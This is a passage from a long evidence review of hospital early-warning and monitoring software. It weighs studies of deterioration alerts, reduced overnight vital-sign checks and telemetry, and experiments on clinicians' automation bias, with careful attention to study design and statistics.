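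At this threshold the software has a sensitivity of only 49%. Staff might have neglected the patients it missed while attending to the flagged ones, but Escobar's team found no increase in deaths among patients without an alert, though these patients went home very slightly later.

It is less clear why the flagged patients did better. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often staff took vital signs or in the treatments they gave, though fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. Practical considerations mostly set the order of the rollout, and only the sequence of the first three hospitals was random. Escobar's team could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. The rapid response nurse may also account for much of the improvement, since a nurse who is free to help at any hour could save lives without a score. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after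 implementation of a rapid response team* reports that hospital deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after a rapid response team started work.

Kaiser went on to use the system at all 21 hospitals, which share the cost of the remote nurses. A single small hospital probably couldn't afford them. Later rollouts elsewhere mostly sent alerts directly to staff in the hospital.

### Sepsis alerts that a clinician confirms

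The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, looks for sepsis and alerts the clinicians treating the patient, who open a page in the record and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

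*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. TREWS has a better record, which the paper attributes partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it.

In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes this result as rare evidence that such an alert can improve outcomes.

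But both groups had alerts, so the comparison measures the effect of a quick confirmation, not of having the software. A doctor who confirms quickly may be less busy or better at treating sepsis. Patients with confusing symptoms may wait longer for a confirmation and be harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it is difficult to adjust for how confusing their symptoms were. Some later articles call the study a trial, which wrongly suggests that somebody assigned patients to a fast or slow response.

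Researchers in Thailand later ran a randomised trial of a different sepsis alert in an emergency department. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that about 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert speeds up treatment. Only three of the eleven studies in the review measured what happened once staff were using the alerts.

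### CHARTwatch and its comparison wards

CHARTwatch monitors general medical patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care*, by the software's developers, describes how the hourly results reach staff. When a patient becomes high-risk, the software pages the charge nurse, who runs the shift, and the medical team's phone, which a resident doctor usually carries. Doctors also see each patient's risk group in the tool they use to hand over patients, and charge nurses get an email twice a day covering everyone on the service. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* notes that nurses used the information to decide whom to watch and who should look after which patient. Nobody screens the alert first, but two people get it at once, so a busy doctor is less likely to be the only one who knows about it.

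Amol Verma and colleagues evaluated CHARTwatch in 2024, using 13,649 general medical admissions. The death rate, excluding palliative care patients, fell from 2.1% before the hospital introduced the system to 1.6% afterwards. The researchers also followed 8,470 admissions to heart, lung and kidney wards in the same hospital, where nobody received alerts. The death rate there also fell, from 2.1% to 1.9%.

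Any change that affected the whole hospital, such as better staffing, should show up on both the CHARTwatch wards and the comparison wards, so subtracting one trend from the other gives a fairer estimate of CHARTwatch's effect. By that estimate, the risk of death was 21% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. The study is encouraging but inconclusive, and it would have looked much more conclusive without the comparison wards.

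### A coloured score that calls nobody

The CONCERN early warning system uses patterns in nurses' charting, an idea that did fairly well in the tests on past records. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours although ward policy requires them only every six. Another nurse might hold back a heart drug because the patient's pulse is 60 when it is usually 90. Both nurses have acted as though something is wrong without raising an alarm.

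Each hour the software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red score. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers see the score in their patient list when they log in, and can click on it to see what produced it. The software doesn't page anyone, so the reviewer is whichever nurse or doctor notices the colour and decides to act.

The cluster-randomised trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use the score or not. It covered 74 units in two American health systems and 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% on the units with the score and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the score, and stays were 11% shorter.

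This study has the strongest design among those that found a large effect. The effect is surprisingly large for a coloured icon that nobody had to respond to, and hospitals should want to see it repeated before they count on a benefit of that size. The researchers had planned to compare units, but they compared individual patients instead because so many moved between units. Patients who spent time on both kinds of unit would tend to make the measured difference smaller, so their movement probably doesn't explain the result.

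Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter. The extra transfers may have helped some patients survive, but a hospital needs enough beds for them. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt the system.

The researchers also worried that nurses might chart differently once they knew software was reading the patterns. They had allowed for a new version of the model every three months, but an interim check at the first site found no need for one. The problem could still appear over a longer period. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

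In another randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read the heart tracings of 15,965 patients and sent warnings directly to doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

### Straight to the response team in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health removed the screening step at 11 hospitals, so its software calls the rapid response team without waiting for a nurse or doctor on the ward to agree. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

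The hospitals used a version of the Epic Deterioration Index, which had done slightly worse than NEWS when Edelson and colleagues compared scores on past records. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) explains how it works. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, blood tests, nurses' assessments and age. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and scores above 60 are red. When a patient turns red, the software sends a notification to the on-duty response team's phones. The team then assesses the patient and decides whether to do anything more.

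The software sends no notification if the patient already has intensive care or is receiving only comfort care, since the team would have little to add. It also sends none if the patient has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. Without the six-hour rule, a patient who stayed red all afternoon could set off a new notification every 15 minutes, and the team would soon start ignoring the notifications.

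The six-hour rule has a drawback, however. Suppose the team sees a patient at 2 p.m. and leaves him on the ward, and he gets much worse at 5 p.m. The software won't notify the team again before 8 p.m., so he depends on a nurse to notice and call. The rule for sepsis alerts seems even riskier, because a sepsis alert that everyone ignored could block a call that someone would have answered. Duke University's hospitals have a similar rule. Their own deterioration tool silences all notifications about a patient for six hours after each page, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. Because these pauses reduce the attention that the software is meant to add, a hospital should count how many patients deteriorate during them.

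### What the New Jersey figures mean

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients. After the AI tool's rollout, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds of death before the rollout were 23.1/76.9, or 0.30. Multiplying by 0.82 gives odds of 0.246, or a mortality of about 19.8%. After adjustment for differences between the patients in the two periods, mortality therefore fell by roughly 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. That would still be about one death fewer for every 30 high-risk patients, a large benefit if the software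 and the response team caused it.

The extra calls alone probably can't account for the drop in deaths. Out of every 1,000 high-risk stays, about 122 more had a call than before, and about 33 fewer ended in death. If the whole benefit came from the extra calls, more than one in four of them would have saved a life. Earlier arrival may have helped some patients the team would have seen anyway, but something else probably changed too.

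RWJBarnabas spent years on the programme, first at its main academic hospital and then at the other ten. It trained clinicians, put alerts in the electronic record and set up the automatic notifications. The researchers think the benefit probably came from the programme as a whole, including greater awareness among staff. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that it came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

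A before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of these parts, because they are all present in the "after" period. A nurse who has just had training on deterioration may call for help sooner even without a notification, and staff may be more careful when they know that management is counting deaths. Other changes in those years, such as in staffing or the treatment of common illnesses, could also affect the result. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, gave this as their reason for introducing their system in stages. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly calls the New Jersey result an association, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" that the notifications reduced deaths.

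Two less obvious problems concern who was in the study and when they died. The high-risk group consists of patients whose score went above 60, and the score depends on what nurses chart. If nurses took more measurements after the training, they would catch more brief peaks, and some patients who were less ill would join the group. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died, and more frequent charting added another 331 patients with a mortality of only 5%. The group's mortality would drop from 23.1% to 18.6% without anyone being saved. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the adjustment for risk would remove at least part of the effect, but the size of the high-risk group still matters as well as its mortality.

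The study also counted deaths in hospital. A visit from the response team can lead to a conversation about whether the patient wants more treatment, and some patients then go home or to a hospice to die. That may be what they want, but it lowers the hospital's death rate without prolonging anyone's life. Kaiser avoided this problem by counting all deaths within 30 days of an alert.

### Patients just below the threshold

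Nahass and colleagues had a comparison group of patients whose scores came close to the red threshold without crossing it, which helps with some of these doubts. The same newly trained staff looked after these patients in the same hospitals and years, but their scores never set off a notification. If their mortality fell as much as that of the red patients, that would suggest the notifications had little effect, whereas a fall only among the red patients would be hard to explain by general improvements in care.

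The Rutgers Health announcement gives no results for this group. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt, because training staff to take red scores seriously may do little for a patient with a high yellow score. Patients just below the threshold are also less ill than most of those above it, so they may have had less to gain from better care.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports a study at Stanford's hospital that used the same idea more strictly. The hospital used the same Epic score with a threshold of 65, where an alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to assess the patient together. A patient whose highest score is 64 is hardly different from one who reaches 66, but only the second sets off an alert, so if outcomes jump at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason. A general improvement in care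 can't produce the jump in this method, called a regression discontinuity design, because all the patients are in hospital during the same period.

The hospital admitted 9,938 patients to the units involved between January 2021 and November 2022, according to The Hospitalist. At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of a serious escalation by about 10 percentage points, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 20. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, so it is little guide to the alert's effect on someone who scores 85.

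The Stanford researchers counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, along with intensive care transfer and cardiac arrest, because they hoped the nurse and doctor would deal with the problem first. In New Jersey, more calls meant that the system was working. A hospital therefore can't compare the two approaches by the number of calls. Intensive care transfers are hardly a better measure, since they fell at Kaiser, rose in the CONCERN trial and stayed about the same in New Jersey, while deaths fell in all three.

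RWJBarnabas could have learned more from its rollout by first training the staff at all 11 hospitals and then turning on the notifications one hospital at a time, in random order. Every hospital would still have received the system, and the researchers could have seen whether deaths fell when the training ended or when the notifications began.

### From calling for help to proposing treatment

In all these studies the software summons or informs people, who then choose the treatment. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, used only past records to test models that would also suggest treatments, such as fluids or antibiotics. Doctors reviewed the charts of 3,995 patients whom an older version of eCART had flagged, and decided which treatments each one had needed. The models were fairly good at predicting the need for drugs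 that correct the heart rhythm, with an average AUROC of 0.87, but poor at predicting the need for blood thinners, at 0.66.

The chart review also suggests that alerts are more useful than their usual accuracy figures imply. The reviewers found a real deterioration in 2,480 of the flagged patients (62%). Most of a score's alerts look false when researchers count only deaths and transfers to intensive care in the next day, but some of those alerts are for patients who were getting worse and recovered on the ward because staff treated them.

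A suggested treatment would be harder to review than a call for help, because a tired doctor may accept an unsuitable drug that is already on the screen. Pulick and colleagues found that many patients had not yet received the treatment they needed when the score rose, so suggesting treatments could save time. A trial would have to measure how often patients received the wrong treatment as well as how much sooner they were treated.

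### Does it matter who gets the alert?

None of these studies directly compared kinds of review, for example by assigning some wards to a remote nurse who screens alerts and others to a system that calls the response team at once. The closest is *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022), which compared two periods at a hospital in Riyadh. In the first, ward nurses worked out warning scores and called the response team themselves. In the second, a wireless network sent the vital signs and scores to the team automatically. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient days.

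This favours the automatic call, but the new network may also have made the measurements more complete or more prompt, and the study was another before-and-after comparison. A British hospital had similar results after a similar change. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, report that notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, while deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263.

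Kaiser, which used remote nurses, and RWJBarnabas, which did not, reported similar reductions in the risk of death among flagged patients. Perhaps having nurses screen alerts remotely adds little when a capable team is ready to respond, but the scores, patients and study designs were too different to say. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the software sent alerts to nurses, doctors or the response team on some wards. On others, it generated alerts but sent them to nobody. Medical Economics reports fewer deaths within 30 days among the 1,000 or more patients on the wards that got alerts, but the study did not separate the results by who received the alerts.

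At Barnes-Jewish, sending the alert to the response team instead of a ward nurse did not reduce deaths either, so choosing the right recipient does not guarantee a benefit. A hospital deciding between these arrangements should probably first consider who is free to go to the bedside at night, because an alert is of little use to a team that can't come.

| Setting | Who first dealt with the alert | Design | Result |
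|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes-Jewish, 2013 | Ward nurse | Randomised | No difference in deaths or intensive care transfers |
| Barnes-Jewish, 2014 | Rapid response team | Randomised, 571 patients | No difference in deaths or intensive care transfers, but shorter stays |
| Advance Alert Monitor, 19 hospitals | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse, then physician | Staggered rollout, mostly not in random order | Risk of death within 30 days 16% lower |
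| TREWS, five hospitals | Treating clinician | Quick confirmations compared with slow or absent ones | Mortality 3.3 points lower with quick confirmation |
| CHARTwatch, Toronto | Medical team and charge nurse | Before and after, with comparison wards | Deaths 1.6% against 2.1%, but no clear difference from the comparison wards' trend |
| Heart-tracing alerts, 2024 | Physician | Randomised | Deaths within 90 days 3.6% against 4.3% |
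| Stanford | Nurse and doctor together | Patients just above and just below the threshold | Fewer escalations near the threshold |
| Riyadh | Response team, instead of ward nurse | Before and after | Fewer resuscitations |
| CONCERN, 74 units | Any nurse or prescriber who noticed the score | Cluster-randomised | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95%, with more unplanned intensive care transfers |
| RWJBarnabas, 11 hospitals | Rapid response team | Before and after, with a group just below the threshold | Deaths 18.6% against 23.1% among high-risk patients |

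## Trials of software that reduces monitoring

Researchers who test software that reduces monitoring must look for harm among the patients whom staff watch less. Several teams have started by no longer waking stable patients at night to take their vital signs, which seems fairly safe.

### Skipping the night checks

Nader Najafi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such software on the general medical service at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), between March and November 2019. The software used a patient's age, blood tests, earlier vital signs and day of stay to estimate the chance that their vital signs would be normal that night. If the chance was at least 90%, the software notified the physician through the electronic record. The night checks went ahead unless the physician cancelled them, and the physician could also dismiss the notification for an hour or until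 the next day.

The team randomly assigned 966 hospital stays to the notifications and 964 to usual care. They mainly hoped to prevent delirium, a sudden confusion that lack of sleep can contribute to. Nurses recorded delirium in 11% of stays with notifications and 13% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The number of checks fell from 1.41 to 0.97 a night. *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*, in The Hospitalist, reports that the longest period in which staff left the patient undisturbed grew by about 23 minutes, to just under five hours. Its reviewer was not surprised that such a small change had little effect on a condition with many causes. The patients were also fairly young, with an average age of 53.

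Patient Safety Solutions' *Spin or Not* (2022) reports that physicians did not order the reduced checks the software proposed 40% of the time, and that staff did not carry out the order on 35% of nights. If the rates at which physicians ordered the reduced checks and staff carried them out can be multiplied, patients had the reduced checks only about 39% of the time. Najafi and colleagues suspected that busy nurses and assistants took the readings out of habit, without noticing that the order had changed.

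That habit may have made the trial safer. A patient missed a check only if the software labeled the night low-risk, a physician agreed, and a nurse or assistant followed the order. Some staff who took the readings anyway may have thought the patient looked ill.

The label was wrong fairly often. ACSH's *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream* quotes the researchers as saying 94% of the nights above the threshold had normal vital signs, so about 6% did not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the software correctly predicted abnormal vital signs 70% of the time, which presumably means it missed 30% of the abnormal nights.

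However, most abnormal readings are not emergencies. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes a study of 354 stable children on a surgical service, 62% of whom had at least one abnormal reading at night. Only 1.4% went to intensive care. The review takes this as a sign that routine night checks have limited value, but 58% of the abnormal readings led staff to intervene, usually by giving a drug. Some of those children might have become sicker if nobody had taken the reading, much as the pneumonia patients with asthma would have without intensive care.

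### Stopping heart monitors

An earlier UCSF trial aimed to reduce unnecessary time on heart monitors. In *Assessment of a Targeted Electronic Health Record Intervention to Reduce Telemetry Duration*, Najafi, Cucina and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned six medical teams to receive an alert and six to carry on as usual. The software compared each patient's time on the monitor with a recommended limit, such as 24 hours for severe sepsis or 72 hours for a blood clot in the lungs, and made no prediction about the patient.

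The alert appeared only between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., while a physician was entering orders, so that it would mostly reach the patient's own team. The physician could stop the monitoring, order more or dismiss the alert. Physicians stopped the monitoring in response to 124 of 200 alerts. Average monitoring time fell from 50.0 to 41.3 hours per stay.

Software can also end monitoring by default. In *Decrease in Inpatient Telemetry Utilization Through a System-Wide Electronic Health Record Change* (2018), Edholm and colleagues compared 35,871 patients before and after an American hospital made changes that included automatic expiry of monitoring orders. Monitoring fell by 65% on the service that also had training, feedback and a financial incentive. According to Najafi and colleagues, where only the electronic record changed, the reduction was close to the 17% in their own study. If so, asking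 physicians first may reduce monitoring almost as much as ending it by default, although the two hospitals may differ in other ways.

### What the counts can rule out

Both UCSF teams concluded that their software reduced monitoring safely. They looked for misses by counting emergencies: transfers to intensive care, calls to the rapid response team, and "code blue" calls, which usually mean that a patient's heart or breathing has stopped. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts, without adjusting for patients who shared a team or had more than one stay.

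| Trial and event | With the software | Usual care | Possible effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night checks: intensive care transfer | 49 of 966 | 47 of 964 | 30% lower to 54% higher |
| Night checks: rapid response call | 68 of 966 | 55 of 964 | 13% lower to 74% higher |
| Night checks: code blue | 2 of 966 | 9 of 964 | 98% lower to 7% higher |
| Heart monitors: rapid response call | 30 of 499 | 32 of 567 | 34% lower to 73% higher |
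| Heart monitors: medical emergency | 2 of 499 | 2 of 567 | 92% lower to nearly 16 times as high |

In the night trial, intensive care transfers were almost equally common in the two groups, but the counts are compatible with about 21 extra transfers per 1,000 stays. The heart monitor trial had four medical emergencies in total, too few to tell whether stopping the monitors caused any.

The code blue result shows how much small counts can vary by chance. Skipping a blood pressure reading at 2 a.m. is unlikely to have prevented seven cardiac arrests, although one could almost conclude that from the counts, which were 2 in the group with the notifications and 9 in the other. If the counts had been reversed, many hospitals would probably have dropped the idea.

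Detecting a rise in such events would take a much larger trial. About 0.6% of stays across both groups involved a code blue. If fewer night checks raised that rate by half, to 0.9%, researchers would need about 13,000 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, more than 13 times as many as at UCSF.

Even that assumes staff always follow the software. If patients get the quiet night only four times in ten, a 50% rise would look like a rise of about 20%, and the trial would need roughly 70,000 stays in each group. The heart monitor trial has the same weakness, because its 499 stays include only 124 decisions to stop. Najafi and colleagues also chose its size to detect a fall in monitoring hours, not a rise in emergencies.

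The counts also leave out delays in finding a patient. If a patient begins to deteriorate at midnight and a nurse finds them at 6 a.m., there is one rapid response call, just as there would have been at midnight, even though the delay may have harmed the patient. Researchers could look for such delays by comparing how ill patients were when help arrived.

### A sign on the door

A smaller trial came closer to leaving the decision to software. Edelson, who helped develop eCARTv5, and colleagues randomly assigned adult surgical patients at the University of Chicago to usual care or to a score-based plan. *Acuity Based Nighttime Vital Sign Assessments*, which they presented in 2019, describes how the software computed each patient's eCART score at 10 p.m. Patients with low scores had a sign on the door instructing nurses to avoid taking vital signs that night. The description does not mention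 a physician having to confirm that a patient's score was low.

The nurse could still check a patient if their condition changed or a monitor alarmed, according to the registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, Veeva's *Identifying At Risk Patients and Predicting Deterioration of In Patients*. The entry also excludes patients whose doctors had ordered heart monitoring, which probably kept out some of those at higher risk. The software therefore decided on routine checks for patients whom staff had already screened to some extent.

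The entry lists 166 participants. MedPath's copy of it, *Identifying At Risk Patients Predicting Deterioration*, defines harm as a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the score. If half the participants were in the score-based group and none of those 83 were harmed, the trial still could not rule out a 3.6% risk of harm per patient, by the rule of three.

Serious events were also likely to be rare. *Vital sign collection based on patient risk for clinical deterioration* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes an earlier study at the same university that recorded 1,699 adverse events in 182,828 patient-days, or about one every 108 patient-days. At that rate, about four events would be expected among 83 patients who each spent five nights in the trial, and fewer if the patients had low scores. Doubling the risk might therefore add only two or three events.

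Edelson nevertheless told Webb (2019) that hospitals may be able to move resources away from night checks on low-risk patients. She also thought the definition of low risk was probably too narrow and that more patients could benefit. She may be right, but a wider definition would include sicker patients, and the trial was too small to show that reducing night checks was safe even for the original group.

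### Half the patients asleep

A more ambitious plan has been tested only on past records. In *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*, Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020) built a neural network from seven years of data at 14 hospitals in the Northwell Health system in New York. The model uses the patient's age, earlier vital signs and Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older score similar to NEWS. At 10 p.m. it predicts whether, before 6 a.m., the patient's MEWS will reach 7, the level at which Northwell's staff have to act.

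At the chosen threshold, the model would let patients sleep on about half of all nights and would still identify almost 99% of the unstable ones. Tóth and colleagues estimate that it would miss instability on 2 in every 10,000 patient-nights. A hospital with 500 patients would have about 37 misses a year. The overall rate includes nights when nurses would wake the patient anyway, so the rate among patients left asleep is about 4 in 10,000.

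When the researchers tested the model on four months of newer records, they hid the readings from any night it had classified as stable, because nobody would have taken those readings in real use. This made the test more realistic than many others, and the model performed about as well as before. A simple formula that used only the latest readings had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.966 for the neural network, and would have let staff skip readings on 7% fewer nights.

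Tóth and colleagues examined the 132 misses in their main test. Most were marginal, and 77% of the patients had a MEWS of exactly 7. On average, the patients' vital signs had been steady for three days before they suddenly got worse during the night. A physician checking these labels against the chart would probably have agreed with nearly all of them, so requiring this check would have added little protection unless the physician also saw the patient. Even a visit at 10 p.m. might have been too early to detect the deterioration.

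The researchers suggest that nurses could catch most of the 132 misses by looking at sleeping patients on their rounds, since 86 of those patients were breathing more than 20 times a minute. A continuous heart monitor that alarmed above 110 beats a minute would have found 113. Either precaution seems sensible, though the second would replace occasional checks with continuous monitoring all night. It is also unclear how many of the 113 would have had such a fast pulse if nobody had woken them.

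A MEWS of 7 is only a warning sign, and the study did not examine deaths or intensive care transfers. Cancelling the night checks would remove the readings used to find such misses, so Northwell would need another way to find them, such as checking a random sample of patients labelled stable.

### Stepping down after surgery

Surgeons and nurses also decide when patients can move to a bed with less monitoring or go home. At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, researchers developed a model that predicts whether a patient can safely leave hospital after the second day following surgery. Schepers, van Bommel and Grünhagen (2022) report an AUROC of 0.88 in 1,677 patients who had gastrointestinal or cancer operations. They note that a good result at one academic hospital may not carry over to others.

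The hospital has since planned a study of similar software in use. The registry entry for Erasmus Medical Center's *Evaluation of Clinical Effectiveness and Implementation* lists a start date of June 2026 and a target of 103 patients. The software gives a yes or no answer on whether the patient is ready for early rehabilitation. According to Syfrah, a website that lists trials, the treating physicians remain fully responsible for every decision.

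The study's main measure is the share of patients who need an unplanned return to more intensive care within 30 days of an early move, which is well suited to finding misses. But if 5 of the 103 patients needed one, the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 11%. Surgeons might accept a rate of 1.6% but not 11%.

Danish researchers have reported results from software that estimates the risk of death within a year for patients having surgery for colorectal cancer. Staff give more intensive care to patients at higher risk. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 32% to 36% fewer patients had complications. This was another before-and-after comparison, without random assignment.

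An overall result like this is also weak evidence about patients who get less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are high-risk and extra care prevents 30 complications among them, while lighter care causes 5 among the other 900. The hospital would report 25 fewer complications. To learn whether the lighter care was safe, it would have to compare the low-risk patients with similar patients who had the usual care.

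ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) describes a model from Leiden intended to help doctors decide when patients can leave intensive care. The model estimates the risk of readmission and shows which patient characteristics contributed to it.

### Going home with a sensor

Hospitals can make early discharge less dangerous by continuing to monitor patients at home. Van Dam, Leenen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Healthdot*, studied 679 patients who went home on the day of weight-loss surgery wearing a small monitor. They consider same-day discharge safe and feasible, but found no consistent trends in the monitor's data that predicted problems. They suggest that the whole programme, including online contact with a nurse, may matter more.

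So a device that records a patient's pulse all night can still give no useful warning of a complication. That is a risk for anyone who would rely on a sensor to make up for a wrong low-risk label, as the sponsor of Drug A might. There were again too few patients to learn much about the rarest harms. Even if none of the 679 had died, the true risk of death could be as high as 1 in 226.

Continuous monitoring might instead help doctors decide who can go home. *Continuous monitoring of patients in and after the acute admission ward* describes a plan for a randomised trial to test whether continuous measurement of heart and breathing rates increases the share of patients who can safely go home directly from the admission ward. Doctors would monitor patients more closely for a short time to learn who could safely go without monitoring, because a night of steady readings is better evidence than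 a few normal ones.

### Taking the clinician away

The UCSF night trial tested the software together with physicians, who left the usual checks in place 40% of the time. Its finding of no clear increase in emergencies therefore doesn't show that a hospital can safely cancel the checks without asking physicians. *Study Proves Value of EHR CDS Tool in Refining Overnight Workloads* (Wicklund, 2022) quotes the researchers as saying that physicians usually agreed with the software, but safety depends on which patients they disagreed about.

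Suppose the software labels 1,000 patients low-risk, 10 of whom will deteriorate overnight, and physicians keep the checks for 400 of the 1,000. If they choose those 400 no better than chance, about 4 of the 10 will be checked and 6 will not. If they are good at spotting patients who look unwell, 8 might be checked and 2 missed. Without the physicians' review, all 10 would go unchecked, up from 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. Readers can't tell from the published totals which case is closer to the truth.

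Researchers could begin by reporting results separately for labels that physicians accepted and labels they did not. This comparison would be inconclusive because patients in the second group kept their checks, and staff may have prevented some emergencies. A better trial would randomly assign patients labeled low-risk to a group in which a physician must confirm the label or a group in which it takes effect automatically. Every patient could wear a sensor that recorded vital signs all night and alerted staff only if a reading became dangerous, so that researchers could count misses in both groups without waiting for cardiac arrests. If the trial showed that the physicians' choices made no difference, the hospital would have good reason to stop interrupting them.

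## Experiments on clinicians who check the software

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best evidence about reviewers comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answer and sometimes make the software wrong on purpose. A doctor on a ward who accepts 99 labels out of 100 may be careless or may be right to trust the software. In an experiment, researchers can tell which is true because they include errors that a careful reviewer should reject.

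In the usual design, clinicians first judge some cases alone to set a baseline. They then judge other cases with the software's output on the screen, which is correct for some cases and wrong for others. If they do worse with wrong output than they did alone, the output has caused mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, which is called automation bias. Without the baseline, researchers couldn't separate these mistakes from the ones clinicians make anyway on hard cases.

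### The 2023 experiment on respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. In a web survey, they asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer supply their blood with enough oxygen. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, usually from smoking) can cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

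Each clinician read nine cases, with symptoms, blood tests and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three diagnoses was. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

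| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good. Suppose a hospital's model works well for most patients but behaves like a biased model for a share *w* of them. Without heatmaps, showing clinicians its output helps on average only if 2.9 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 11.3 × *w*, which means *w* must be below about 20%.

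The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points, but they may have had no effect, since the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the explanations to make the model's flaws easy to spot. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for patients over 80 highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told them that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees highlighted bone must work out that the model is guessing the patient's age, and then that its rating is worthless. A written rule, such as "everyone over 80 probably has pneumonia", might have been easier to reject, as the rule about asthma was, but the experiment didn't test one.

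According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity. That means clinicians accepted diagnoses that the patients did not have, so the experiment is better evidence about false alarms than about false reassurance. The experiment is also dated, since it ended in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. Its participants were fairly young and knew that their answers would not harm any patient.

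### Wrong reassurance

A follow-up by the same team is closer to the problem of a wrong low-risk label. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of the same illness and recorded which treatments they chose. The main analysis covers the diagnoses that the model nearly always got wrong. For these, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when shown the model's ratings.

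Both kinds of error increased. Clinicians gave treatment in 55% of the decisions where none was needed, up from 40%. They failed to treat 41% of the conditions that needed treatment, up from 31%. A model that wrongly rates heart failure as unlikely therefore makes a doctor less likely to treat it, even with the X-ray and blood results on the same page. But the clinicians missed nearly a third of the conditions that needed treatment when they worked without the software, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors would catch everything if it switched the model off.

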